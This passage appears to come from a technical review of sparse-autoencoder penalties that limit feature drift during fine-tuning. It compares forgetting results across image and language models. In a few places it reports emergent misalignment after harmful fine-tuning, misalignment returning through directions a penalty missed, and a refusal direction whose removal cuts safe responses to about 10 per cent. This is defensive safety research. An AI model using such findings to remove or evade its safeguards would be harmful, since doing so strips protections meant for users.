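The misalignment returned even when the later layers were frozen, so changes to those layers were not necessary for it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at layer 20 with the original model's for each generated token. This eliminated the misaligned answers, which suggests that the harmful signal was already present at layer 20, but in directions that the 20 features did not cover. A new search found other features that could cause misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower during longer training.

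A drawback of selective protection is that the model can use the features a penalty leaves free to produce the behaviour that the penalty was meant to stop.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether different kinds of harmful training produce a common misalignment direction. In its experiments, the similarity between a prompt's hidden states and those of the training data strongly predicted how misaligned the answer would be. BLOCK-EM's features transfer to six other datasets, which suggests that some of the mechanism is shared. However, five of the six closely resemble the financial advice data, so less similar datasets would be a better test.

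BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off between safety and learning than four alternatives, including a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities (KL regularisation). Kaczér and colleagues had found that KL regularisation prevents misalignment but hinders tasks that require behaviour unlike the original model's. The best defence in their experiments was to mix in ordinary instruction data, chosen because an aligned model assigned much higher probability to the answers than misaligned models did. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare BLOCK-EM with that method.

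### Abilities that remain untested

The best evidence that an SAE penalty preserves pretrained abilities comes from image recognition. Morelli and colleagues tested CLIP before and after fine-tuning, using several datasets it had not trained on. They did not test whether the model could still match images with full captions, a task closer to its pretraining.

The evidence for language models is much more limited. SASFT reports scores for mathematics, code, translation and reasoning, but none from before fine-tuning. BLOCK-EM reports a score from before fine-tuning, but it is for misalignment. Its main measures of quality are the rates of incoherent answers and refusals, and a model could lose much of its mathematical ability or factual knowledge without changing either rate.

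Safety has a similar gap. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reviews evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. Training on harmless data is more common than training on deliberately bad advice, but BLOCK-EM's experiments don't cover it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) addresses it by preserving the structure of the dense hidden states involved in refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about as often as against the original models. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses SAE features, but to teach a model safer behaviour rather than to preserve its existing safeguards.

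## Is it the sparse features that help? Comparisons with dense and random targets

A method that penalises drift in SAE features has to compute the dense hidden states first, so it could penalise drift in those directly. If this simpler penalty works as well, the benefit comes from limiting changes to the model's internal state, and the SAE adds nothing. Several experiments compare the two kinds of target, but most also change something else.

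### Dense matching in image models

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed a dense penalty called LDIFS. It adds the squared drift in the hidden states to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LDIFS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{x}\lVert \Phi^{\mathrm{now}}(x)-\Phi^{\mathrm{old}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

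Here $\Phi(x)$ joins the hidden states from several layers into one long vector, and the sum runs over the $N$ training images of the new task. The method needs neither old data nor an SAE.

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model separately on each of ten image datasets. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen hidden states for each of the other datasets, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the accuracies. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the ten fine-tuning datasets. The penalty on weights is the squared distance from the original weights, without EWC's importance scores.

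| Fine-tuned on | No penalty | Penalty on weights | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| ImageNet | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

LDIFS had the best average in eight of the ten cases, and its accuracy on the new task was never more than 0.7 points below that of fine-tuning without a penalty. If the selectivity argument is right, the drop should be larger, because a dense penalty resists harmless drift as well as harmful drift. These datasets are a weak test of this, though, since the model scored above 94 per cent on six of them with every method.

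The evaluation can also understate forgetting. It trains a new classifier, which can adapt to hidden states that have shifted, so it does not detect readout misalignment.

The LDIFS penalty limited drift on other images even though it covered only images from the new task. After fine-tuning on satellite images, the hidden states for traffic signs and everyday objects stayed close to their original values. A penalty on new data can therefore protect features that the new data don't activate, at least when it covers several layers, since matching only the last layer preserved much less.

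The choice of layers also affected comparisons with older methods. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues trained the model on house numbers, then on everyday objects, then on aerial photographs. Accuracy on house numbers ended 0.4 points below its peak with LDIFS and 3.2 points below with Less Forgetting Learning, which penalises drift in the last layer.

### Dense matching in a language model

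Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that developed SAE-FD, tested dense matching on Llama-3.1 8B in *GeRe*. Their anchors were 1,000 ordinary texts from a public pretraining corpus, each paired with the last-layer hidden states the model produced for it before any fine-tuning. They trained the model on 15 tasks in a row, mostly classification and question answering, and used the same anchors throughout.

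Because the experiments all used the same texts, they show how much the results depend on what the model has to match. The table gives results for full fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. MMLU measures knowledge that the model had before the first task, and the original model scored 66.5 on it. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

| Target on the stored texts | MMLU | 15 new tasks | Combined |
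|---|---|---|---|
| Stored texts not used | 38.3 | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| Next tokens (ordinary replay) | 50.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| Next tokens and the original output probabilities | 51.0 | 42.0 | 46.1 |
| Next tokens and hidden states, squared error, weight 1 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 60.6 |
| Next tokens and hidden states, squared error, weight 100 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 66.2 |
| Next tokens and hidden states, margin loss, weight 100 | 60.7 | 74.1 | 66.7 |

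Matching hidden states did far better than matching output probabilities, although the output loss was tested at only one weight. Matching hidden states also raised the score on the 15 tasks, even though none of the stored texts came from them. No SAE method for language models has a comparable measurement of pretrained knowledge before and after fine-tuning.

The margin loss in the last row is a looser form of dense matching. It sorts each entry of the hidden state into one of three ranges: more than one standard deviation below that entry's mean, more than one above it, or in between. An entry adds to the loss only if it leaves its range. For an entry with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a fall from 1.4 to 1.1 adds nothing, while a fall from 1.4 to 0.7 adds 0.3. So dense matching can tolerate small or unimportant changes without a dictionary of features.

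This tolerance raised the combined score by 0.6 points at a weight of 100. Increasing the weight of the squared error from 1 to 100 raised the combined score by 5.5 points. With LoRA, the margin loss scored 2.2 points higher than the squared error, but it scored lower, at 68.5 against 68.9, when every training batch had to include four of the stored texts.

The best weight also depended on the set-up. With LoRA, raising the weight of the margin loss to 100 lowered the average on the new tasks from 75.1 to 63.9. Comparing two targets at a single weight can therefore reflect how well that weight suits each target.

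### SAE-FD against raw squared error

In the SAE-FD paper, Zhang and colleagues cite GeRe as evidence that matching dense states directly is suboptimal. They also compare SAE-FD with a version that applies squared error to the 4,096 outputs of the last MLP. This is the only direct comparison of sparse and dense targets in a language model among the 2026 methods. The last column again gives the average score just after learning each task, calculated from AA and BWT.

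| Model | Target | AA | BWT | Average just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | SAE features | 53.50 | −0.69 | 54.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | Raw MLP outputs | 51.31 | −0.96 | 52.2 |
| Mistral-7B | SAE features | 57.13 | −1.47 | 58.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Raw MLP outputs | 56.80 | −3.33 | 59.7 |

SAE-FD scored higher than the raw version on both measures with both models, but for different reasons. On Vicuna, both versions forgot similarly little, and nearly all of SAE-FD's 2.2-point lead in AA was present right after the model learned each task, as expected from the selectivity argument. On Mistral, the raw version learned the new tasks better but forgot more of them, as one would expect from any weaker penalty.

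It is unclear whether the raw penalty was weaker. Zhang and colleagues call it raw MSE distillation and do not say whether it kept the cosine loss or the adaptive weight. If it used a fixed weight, the weighting rule alone could explain the Mistral result. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, replacing the adaptive weight with a fixed one worsened SAE-FD's BWT by 1.92 points, close to the 1.86-point gap on Mistral.

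Even the same adaptive rule could give the two targets' penalties different shares of the total loss, because it caps the weight at 10. Suppose the task loss is 1 and the raw error is 0.001. The weight would have to be about 176 for the penalty to make up 15 per cent of the total loss. At the cap of 10, the penalty would make up only 1 per cent. A target with larger values would need a weight below the cap, so its penalty would reach the full 15 per cent.

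The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the basis from the effects of the loss's form and strength. The 0.33-point lead in AA on Mistral is too small to be meaningful, since the paper's two AA values for SAE-FD on that model differ by twice as much. The 2.2-point lead on Vicuna is more substantial, but it comes from one run of each version.

A cleaner test would keep SAE-FD's two losses, anchors and weighting rule, but replace the trained encoder with a random matrix of the same size. The random features would also be active on only some tokens, so the penalty would still be selective, but not for anything the SAE had learned. Zhang and colleagues did not run this control.

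### SAE-FT against dense penalties on CLIP

Morelli and colleagues compared SAE-FT with three penalties that act on the same image vector but do not use an SAE. The L1 penalty applies to the absolute drift in the vector's entries, and the L2 penalty applies to the squared drift. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the original model's vectors vary most. The transfer column is an average over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets of objects, none of which the model trained on.

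| Penalty | ImageNet | Four shifted versions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 59.1 | 83.1 |
| L1 | 82.8 | 64.3 | – |
| L2 | 82.8 | 64.5 | 87.8 |
| PCA | 82.6 | 64.5 | – |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 87.8 |

Limiting drift improved accuracy on the shifted images by more than 5 points, while the choice of basis changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that dense penalties such as L2 recover most of the robustness, and they describe the further gain from SAE-FT as marginal. On transfer, SAE-FT beat the L2 penalty by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 but trailed it by 0.5 points on Caltech-101, another collection of everyday objects.

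The near-tie is less surprising given that all four methods keep the image vector close to its original value. SAE-FT includes a dense penalty on changes to the SAE's reconstruction error. The PCA version similarly combines an absolute penalty on drift along the first 16 components with a squared penalty on drift outside them, so it also covers every direction.

SAE-FT did keep more of the original SAE features active, but this had almost no effect on accuracy:

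| Method | Overlap with original active features | Four shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 0.19 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.43 | 64.4 |
| L2 penalty | 0.67 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 0.78 | 64.6 |

WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, replaced more than half of the active features but scored only 0.2 points below SAE-FT. If those features were what made the model robust, replacing them should have lowered its score more. SAE-FT mainly adds a record of which features fine-tuning strengthened or weakened.

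The SAE may have helped on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps. The original CLIP model scored only 11.0 on the shifted test images, so it had a lot to learn. SAE-FT scored 38.1, fine-tuning without a penalty 35.6, and fine-tuning with the dense L2 penalty 34.7. This would be expected if a dense penalty blocks useful changes and a selective one permits them. But SAE-FT's standard deviation over three runs was 1.6, and a weaker dense penalty might have scored closer to SAE-FT. On FMoW, a set of satellite images that CLIP also classified poorly before fine-tuning, SAE-FT and the L2 penalty tied.

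SAE-FT is sensitive to the choice of dictionary, a risk that the L2 penalty does not have. Morelli and colleagues tried four other dictionaries without retuning the penalty, and SAE-FT averaged between 60.7 and 62.4 on the shifted images, lower than with the plain L2 penalty.

### Why matching sparse codes is a weighted dense penalty

Faber and colleagues replaced the SAE's directions with others inside an otherwise unchanged method. Their method, SAGA (sparse autoencoder geometric anchoring), uses an SAE only briefly. After each task, it does the following:

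1. It copies a buffer of up to 500 images sampled from everything seen so far, with their labels.
2. It runs these images through the network and trains a new TopK SAE on the vectors that enter the output layer.
3. For each image, it works out which changes to the vector would affect the SAE's active features most, and stores those directions with the vector itself.
4. It discards the SAE. While the network learns later tasks, SAGA penalises drift along the stored directions.

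The third step relies on the encoder's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each feature activation for a small change in each entry of the hidden state. For a TopK encoder with a ReLU, its rows are the encoder directions $e_k$ of the active features, with zeros for the rest. While the same set $A$ of features stays active, the squared change in the sparse code is therefore the penalty on active features from the selectivity argument, now in matrix form:

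$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 = \lVert J\Delta h\rVert^2 = \Delta h^{\top}(J^{\top}J)\,\Delta h = \sum_{k\in A}(e_k\cdot\Delta h)^2.$$

The matrix $J^{\top}J$ determines how heavily the penalty weights each direction of dense drift, and the SAE affects the penalty only through this matrix. An ordinary L2 penalty uses the identity matrix instead, so it weights all directions equally.

Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions and two active features, with encoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Then

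$$J^{\top}J = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Drift of length 0.1 along (0.89, 0.45), midway between the two features, moves both activations the same way and adds 0.016 to the penalty. Equal drift along the perpendicular direction, (0.45, −0.89), moves them in opposite ways and adds 0.004. Because the two features overlap, the penalty is four times as large for drift along the direction they share as for equal drift along the direction in which they differ.

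SAGA finds such directions with a singular value decomposition of $J$. This gives directions $v_i$ at right angles to one another, ordered by their sensitivity $\sigma_i$. It keeps the first $r$ of them, so the penalty for one image is

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\Delta h)^2.$$

With $r=1$ in the example, drift along (0.45, −0.89) would go unpenalised. In the main experiments, $r$ was 16, equal to the number of active features, so nothing was left out.

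Changes in the sparse codes stop matching dense drift when a different set of features becomes active. Suppose an encoder keeps only the larger of two values, and a hidden state moves slightly, from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01). The active feature switches, so the code goes from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), a squared change of 2.04. SAGA's penalty is only 0.0001 because it still uses the slopes from before the switch. A penalty on the codes can thus be large when two nearly equal features swap places, while SAGA's penalty doesn't account for the swap.

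### SAGA's results and its extra memory

Faber and colleagues tested SAGA in class-incremental learning, with one output layer for all classes. They started from a pretrained vision transformer and split each of three datasets into ten tasks. CUB-200 contains 200 bird species. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three runs. ER is ordinary replay, and ER-ACE is replay with a loss that treats new and old classes differently.

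| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| ER | 45.6 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| DER++ | 57.2 | 68.9 | 58.4 |
| ER-ACE | 63.9 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| SAGA, latest snapshot only | 72.3 | 66.9 | 53.7 |
| SAGA, all snapshots | 76.0 | 73.7 | 61.6 |
| Matching sparse codes, all snapshots | 78.5 | 72.8 | 59.0 |

The full version of SAGA beat the best of the older methods by 12.2, 4.8 and 3.2 points, and it forgot less than any of them. However, it used much more memory, because every method had a buffer of 500 images but SAGA also kept a copy of that buffer from the end of each task. By the tenth task it had nine copies, or up to 4,500 stored images, although many images would appear in several copies. The whole CUB-200 training set has 5,994 images. Faber and colleagues state that they did not match the methods for memory.

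With only the latest snapshot, SAGA was still ahead on CIFAR-100 but fell behind DER++ on the other two datasets. Replay was just as important as the extra snapshots. With all the snapshots but no training on the stored labels, SAGA reached only 51.4 on CIFAR-100. Training took 6.4 to 7.1 times as long as without protection.

SAGA did worse with a smaller network trained from scratch. It scored 28.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with 36.3 for DER++, and 28.3 on TinyImageNet, compared with 32.4 for ER-ACE. Pretrained hidden states are probably more worth preserving than those of a network that has seen only a few classes, but the differences in architecture and data between the two settings could also have contributed.

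The method in the last row of the table keeps each SAE and directly penalises changes in its codes. It did better than SAGA on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet-R. These results don't show whether the penalty should count switches between features, because the two penalties also differ in strength. SAGA divides its penalty by $r$, so with the same weight and the same active features, matching the codes penalises drift 16 times as heavily.

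### Replacing the SAE's directions

Faber and colleagues ran three controls that kept the snapshots, the replay and the form of the penalty, and changed only where the protected directions came from. The first used random directions drawn after each task, the second used the principal components of the stored vectors, and the third used the directions to which the current output layer was most sensitive. They rescaled the weights so that the total weight over all directions was the same in every version. Out of 768 dimensions, they protected 8 directions for CIFAR-100 and 16 for each of the other two datasets. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

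| Source of the directions | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.69 ± 1.07 | 70.68 ± 0.52 | 61.11 ± 0.80 |
| PCA | 74.98 ± 0.55 | 71.64 ± 0.92 | 61.37 ± 0.25 |
| Output layer | 77.34 ± 1.01 | 67.27 ± 1.54 | 56.69 ± 0.25 |
| SAE | 76.08 ± 0.64 | 72.55 ± 1.19 | 61.44 ± 0.30 |

On ImageNet-R, the SAE, PCA and random directions scored within 0.33 points of one another, so choosing the SAE directions made no measurable difference. The SAE directions had the highest mean on CUB-200, but their lead over PCA was 0.9 points, about the size of the standard deviations. On CIFAR-100, they clearly beat random directions but came second to the output layer's directions.

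Anchoring to random directions beats every older method in the previous table on all three datasets. On ImageNet-R, it accounts for 2.75 points of the 3.08-point lead that this version of SAGA had over DER++. It accounts for about half of the lead over the best older method on CUB-200, and nearly two thirds on CIFAR-100. Most of SAGA's advantage therefore comes from anchoring hidden states at all, together with replay and extra snapshots, rather than from what the SAE learned.

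Sixteen random directions out of 768 can offer some protection because they capture, on average, one forty-eighth of the squared length of any drift, and a higher weight can make up for the small fraction. SAGA also draws a new set after every task, so the sets together cover more of the space. Drift that affects many images in a similar way would probably overlap with at least one of them.

The number of directions mattered more than their source on ImageNet-R. In a separate experiment with 64 active features, Faber and colleagues varied how many directions they kept while holding the nominal strength of the penalty constant:

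| Directions kept | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.55 | 70.25 | 59.41 |
| 16 | 76.48 | 74.06 | 61.64 |
| 64 | 79.45 | 74.77 | 64.34 |

Protecting more directions improved accuracy on every dataset. If freedom to learn were the limiting factor, a broader penalty should eventually have reduced accuracy. A penalty on all 768 dimensions would complete this series and be the most direct dense comparison, but Faber and colleagues did not include one.

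With the network trained from scratch, the SAE had the highest mean accuracy at three of the four ranks tested, and PCA led by only 0.06 points at the fourth. Forgetting was lower with PCA at all four. These results varied much more between runs. With 64 directions, the SAE led PCA by 7.1 points, but PCA's standard deviation was 8.1.

### What the old readout depends on

The output layer's directions were the best of the four on CIFAR-100 and the worst on the other two datasets. Faber and colleagues derive a bound that explains why they might be a good choice. For an old linear readout with weight matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, the change in its output satisfies

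$$\lVert W_{\mathrm{out}}\Delta h\rVert \le \alpha\sqrt{\Delta h^{\top}Q\,\Delta h} + \beta\lVert\Delta h\rVert,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix that defines the penalty. The constant $\alpha$ depends on how the readout responds along the protected directions, and $\beta$ is its greatest sensitivity to drift outside them. A small penalty guarantees a small change in the output only if $\beta$ is small too.

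In the two-dimensional example with $r=1$, the direction (0.45, −0.89) is unprotected. A readout of (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 0.45 along it, so drift of length 0.1 would change the output by 0.045 without increasing the penalty. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct the hidden states, so its training does not favour directions that the readout depends on. Using the output layer's own directions as the target addresses this by design.

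Their poor results on CUB-200 and ImageNet-R show that the bound doesn't determine which directions work best. It applies to a frozen readout, but in these experiments the output layer kept training and new classes competed with old ones. Faber and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ for any of the four sources, so we don't know whether the SAE's directions did well when they happened to match those the readout used.

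The four versions also differ in more than one way. The SAE gives each image its own directions, while the other three use one set for a whole snapshot. PCA and the output layer also weight their directions unequally. An untrained TopK encoder would, like the SAE, give each image its own directions. Comparing it with a trained one would show whether the SAE's lead over random directions on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 comes from learned features or only from varying the directions between images.

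### Does the dictionary have to be overcomplete?

An SAE is overcomplete if it has more features than the hidden state has dimensions. The superposition argument requires an overcomplete SAE, because a smaller one cannot separate all the features that a layer represents.

SAGA's main results come from undercomplete SAEs, with 256 features for 768 dimensions. In an appendix, Faber and colleagues varied the dictionary size while keeping 16 features active, for the network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, whose hidden state has 512 dimensions.

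| Features | Relative to dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 | 28.53 ± 0.52 |
| 512 | 1 | 26.67 ± 0.87 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 24.66 ± 5.33 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 28.07 ± 1.41 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 28.10 ± 2.15 |

A dictionary sixteen times as large brought no improvement, so any gain SAGA gets from its SAEs does not depend on separating features in superposition. The codes are still sparse, with 16 of 256 features active, but PCA, which has no sparse code, was close behind on two of the three pretrained benchmarks.

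The appendix is weaker evidence about what a good overcomplete dictionary could do. Each SAE trained on at most 500 vectors for 160 steps, which is very little for 4,096 features. The larger dictionaries may have done no better because none of them learned much.

SAE-FT is a better test in this respect. Its SAE had four times as many features as dimensions and was trained on all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, yet SAE-FT still did no better than an L2 penalty on most benchmarks. Together, the two sets of results make it unlikely that overcompleteness is what protects these image models. Sparsity may still help by selecting different directions for different inputs, but in SAGA's controls with the pretrained network, the SAE beat PCA by about a point at most. It won by more with the network trained from scratch, but those results also varied much more between runs.

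### From images to language

The image experiments all penalise a single vector per image at the end of the encoder. In SAGA, only a linear layer follows this vector, so small drift in it can have only a small effect on the answer. The budget method of Ning and colleagues acts on states as early as layer 9 of Gemma-2 9B, with dozens of layers after it. Those layers may be much more sensitive to drift in some directions than in others. The choice of directions could therefore matter more in a language model, although an SAE trained only to reconstruct hidden states would not necessarily find the sensitive ones.

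The tasks also differ. The ten groups of bird species in CUB-200 probably share most of their visual features, so a selective penalty can leave few of them free to change. Python code and German news, both in TRACE, have less in common, so selectivity should be more likely to help there. The language SAEs are also larger, and the public ones were trained on far more data than SAGA's. So even if sparse and dense penalties perform equally well on images, they may not on text.

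For language models, the direct evidence is still the two pairs of runs with SAE-FD and raw squared error. A better test could follow the GeRe experiments, which held the stored texts fixed and tried more than one weight. It could compare an SAE encoder, a random encoder, principal components and the full hidden state, each at its own best weight and over several runs. If the random encoder did as well as the trained one, and both beat the full hidden state, the benefit would come from penalising fewer directions on each input. To show that the learned features themselves reduce forgetting, the trained encoder would have to clearly beat all three alternatives.

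## When the frozen dictionary stops describing the model

SAGA trains a new SAE after each task, but most of the other methods keep one SAE throughout fine-tuning, usually one trained on the original model. This can undermine the penalty even when its strength is well chosen. The model may drift until the SAE no longer describes its hidden states, and the SAE may have missed part of those states from the start. The features may also be poor units to protect, because they may cover a concept unevenly or differ from one SAE training run to another.

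### SAE-FD's check on Vicuna

The usual measure of how well an SAE fits is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It compares the reconstruction errors with how much the hidden states vary:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert h(x)-\hat{h}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h(x)-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and predicting the average for every input gives 1. Variance explained is 1 minus the FVU.

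Zhang and colleagues tested their frozen Vicuna SAE after each of the eight TRACE tasks, using 500 random samples each time. It explained 94.65 per cent of the variance before fine-tuning and 90.29 per cent after the last task. The cosine similarity between the hidden states and their reconstructions stayed above 0.96. They concluded that fine-tuning reduces reconstruction quality only marginally, which would justify freezing the SAE. But the unexplained share of the variance rose by about four fifths, from 5.35 to 9.71 per cent.

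Zhang and colleagues do not state which training run supplied these hidden states. They present the check as evidence that SAE-FD's own penalty stayed reliable, so the states presumably came from the SAE-FD run. In that run, the penalty pulled the model back toward its anchors at every step from the second task onward. The good fit may therefore be a result of the penalty, and the check can't show how well the SAE would fit without it.

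### CLIP with and without a penalty

Morelli and colleagues trained an SAE on the original CLIP model and applied it to several fine-tuned versions, a comparison that is missing for Vicuna. The last column gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of hidden states are, ignoring rotation and overall scale.

| Model | FVU | Overlap of active features | CKA with the original |
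|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned without a penalty | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| L2 penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Without a penalty, the reconstruction became worse than predicting the average vector for every image. The L2 penalty kept the FVU almost unchanged, even though it does not use an SAE. If a model's states stay close to the original ones, an SAE trained on the original states still describes the model well, whatever keeps them close. Applying the same SAE to the Vicuna model that Zhang and colleagues trained with plain LoRA could show how much of SAE-FD's good fit comes from the penalty.

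An SAE can have an FVU above 1 and still preserve information about its inputs. Suppose two hidden states are the single numbers 2 and 4, and the SAE reconstructs them as 1 and 2. The squared errors add up to 5 and the hidden states' squared distances from their average add up to 2, so the FVU is 2.5, even though the two inputs still have different reconstructions. For CLIP, however, the low overlap and the CKA of 0.40 are further evidence that the hidden states changed a great deal.

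A poor fit does not mean that the model itself is damaged. WiSE-FT had an FVU of 0.65 but was almost as accurate on shifted images as SAE-FT. The CLIP result may not carry over to Vicuna, because Morelli and colleagues trained CLIP's whole image encoder, while Zhang and colleagues trained small corrections to Vicuna's attention matrices.

Drift also affects the targets in SAE-FD. The anchors for the seventh task come from a model that has changed over seven tasks, but the SAE that encodes them was trained on the original model, so it probably describes them less well than the anchors from the first task. The data-free method of Ning and colleagues avoids this problem because its reference is always the original model.

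### Transfer to chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on chat models that had been fine-tuned without an SAE penalty. They trained TopK SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied these SAEs to the chat versions of the same models.

Switching from general text to chat conversations raised the FVU by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent, so the unfamiliar text mattered more than the fine-tuning. Vicuna's SAE also fitted unfamiliar text less well, even before any fine-tuning. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the transferred ones, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens.

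This is much milder than the collapse on CLIP. But chat training covers many subjects, whereas TRACE trains a model for several passes on one narrow task after another, so the hidden states could drift differently.

The active features changed much more than the FVU suggests. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens whose hidden states differed clearly between the base and chat models (cosine similarity below 0.9). These made up 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on depth. On them, the features active in both models were 10 to 50 per cent of those active in either. Each SAE keeps 100 features active, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

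Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly activates existing features in new contexts instead of creating new features. In the chat version of Gemma-2 2B, they combined 64 existing features to approximate the direction that causes refusals. When they removed this approximation from the hidden states, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100 to about 10 per cent.

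If they are right, a penalty on old features can detect much of what fine-tuning does. However, on tokens where the two models' hidden states differed, the SAE's squared error was 30 to 70 per cent of the squared difference between those states, so some of the change may lie outside the dictionary.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on reconstruction alone. It applied public SAEs to models after removing some of their weights, which is a different kind of change from fine-tuning. Removing the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights raised the FVU from 0.011 to 0.077. The SAE still explained more than 92 per cent of the variance, but the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

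### Updating the SAE

If the fit worsens, one remedy is to update the SAE. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes a test of whether this would help. The test compares models trained on AI-generated text with models trained on real text, using both a frozen SAE and a copy that continues training on each new model. If the copy closes the gap between the two kinds of model, the dictionary was only out of date; otherwise, the representation has changed in a way that updating the dictionary can't undo.

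SAGA trains a new SAE at each task boundary, which limits how far the model can drift from its dictionary. But each new SAE has its own features, so stored feature values and lists of protected features no longer apply. Continuing to train the old SAE keeps the feature numbering, but a feature's meaning can still change.

Suppose the SAE has one feature, with encoder direction (1, 0), and the hidden state for an old input is also (1, 0), so the feature's activation is 1. Fine-tuning then rotates the state to (0.6, 0.8). The frozen encoder gives an activation of 0.6, so the squared penalty is 0.16. If the encoder adapts to (0.6, 0.8), the activation on the new state is 1 again. This matches the stored activation, so the penalty would be zero, even though later layers may still depend on the old direction.

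The solution is to store the dense state and encode it again with the updated SAE. The old state (1, 0) then has an activation of 0.6 and the new one has 1, so the penalty is again 0.16. SAE-FD already stores dense states, so it could switch to a new SAE without losing its anchors.

Training the SAE alongside the model would keep the dictionary current, but the same problem would arise at every step. If the penalty's gradient also reached the encoder, training could lower the penalty by making the encoder less sensitive to the drift instead of reducing the drift itself. The SAE would therefore have to learn only from its own reconstruction loss, and the anchors would need re-encoding as the SAE changed. SAE-FD, SAE-FT and the methods of Ning and colleagues all keep the SAE frozen, so their results do not show whether joint training would work.

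### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE can miss part of the hidden state even when the model has not drifted. Suppose a hidden state has three dimensions and the active features read and write only the first two. If training moves the state by (0.2, 0, 0.3), a squared penalty on changes in the active features is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The 0.3 change adds nothing to the penalty, but it still affects any later layer that reads the third dimension.

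How much drift escapes in this way depends on what the penalty compares. The replay variant of Ning and colleagues would detect almost any drift at least partly, because the encoder directions of all its features together probably span the whole space. Their data-free variant can't detect a change that leaves the active features unchanged and pushes no other feature over its threshold.

The residual penalty in SAE-FT also covers the missing part, and would add $0.3^2 = 0.09$ in the example. But this penalty is dense, so the method becomes less selective as the SAE's fit worsens.

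Some SAEs fit badly enough for this to matter. On Ning and colleagues' data, the public SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B explained only about 57 per cent of the variance, so a residual penalty would have had to cover the other 43 per cent. The team trained a replacement SAE for layer 20 that explained about 90 per cent and used it for their Llama results on TRACE.

There is also direct evidence that fine-tuning leaves traces in the part of a hidden state that an SAE misses. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) split hidden states into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual left after subtracting it, then trained detectors on each part to tell whether a document had been in the fine-tuning data. Detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full hidden state, but the residual recovered much of the lost signal. The residual gave better detection than the reconstruction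 in ten combinations of model and SAE across six architecture families. Differences in document length, vocabulary or hidden-state size did not explain the result.

This finding concerns memorised documents, not the loss of older abilities. A detector can also pick up a signal that has no effect on the model's answers. The finding still shows that fine-tuning changes hidden states in ways the features do not capture. A penalty on features alone could leave those changes unconstrained, much as misalignment returned through directions that BLOCK-EM's 20 features did not cover.

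Variance is also an imperfect measure of what the SAE misses, since a direction with little variance can have a large effect on the output. A more direct test is to replace the hidden state with its reconstruction and measure how much the next-token prediction loss rises. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) reduced this rise by 20 to 50 per cent by also training the SAE to preserve the model's output probabilities during the last 25 million tokens. An SAE trained this way should capture more of what later layers use, which makes it a promising choice for a penalty, but the experiments did not measure forgetting.

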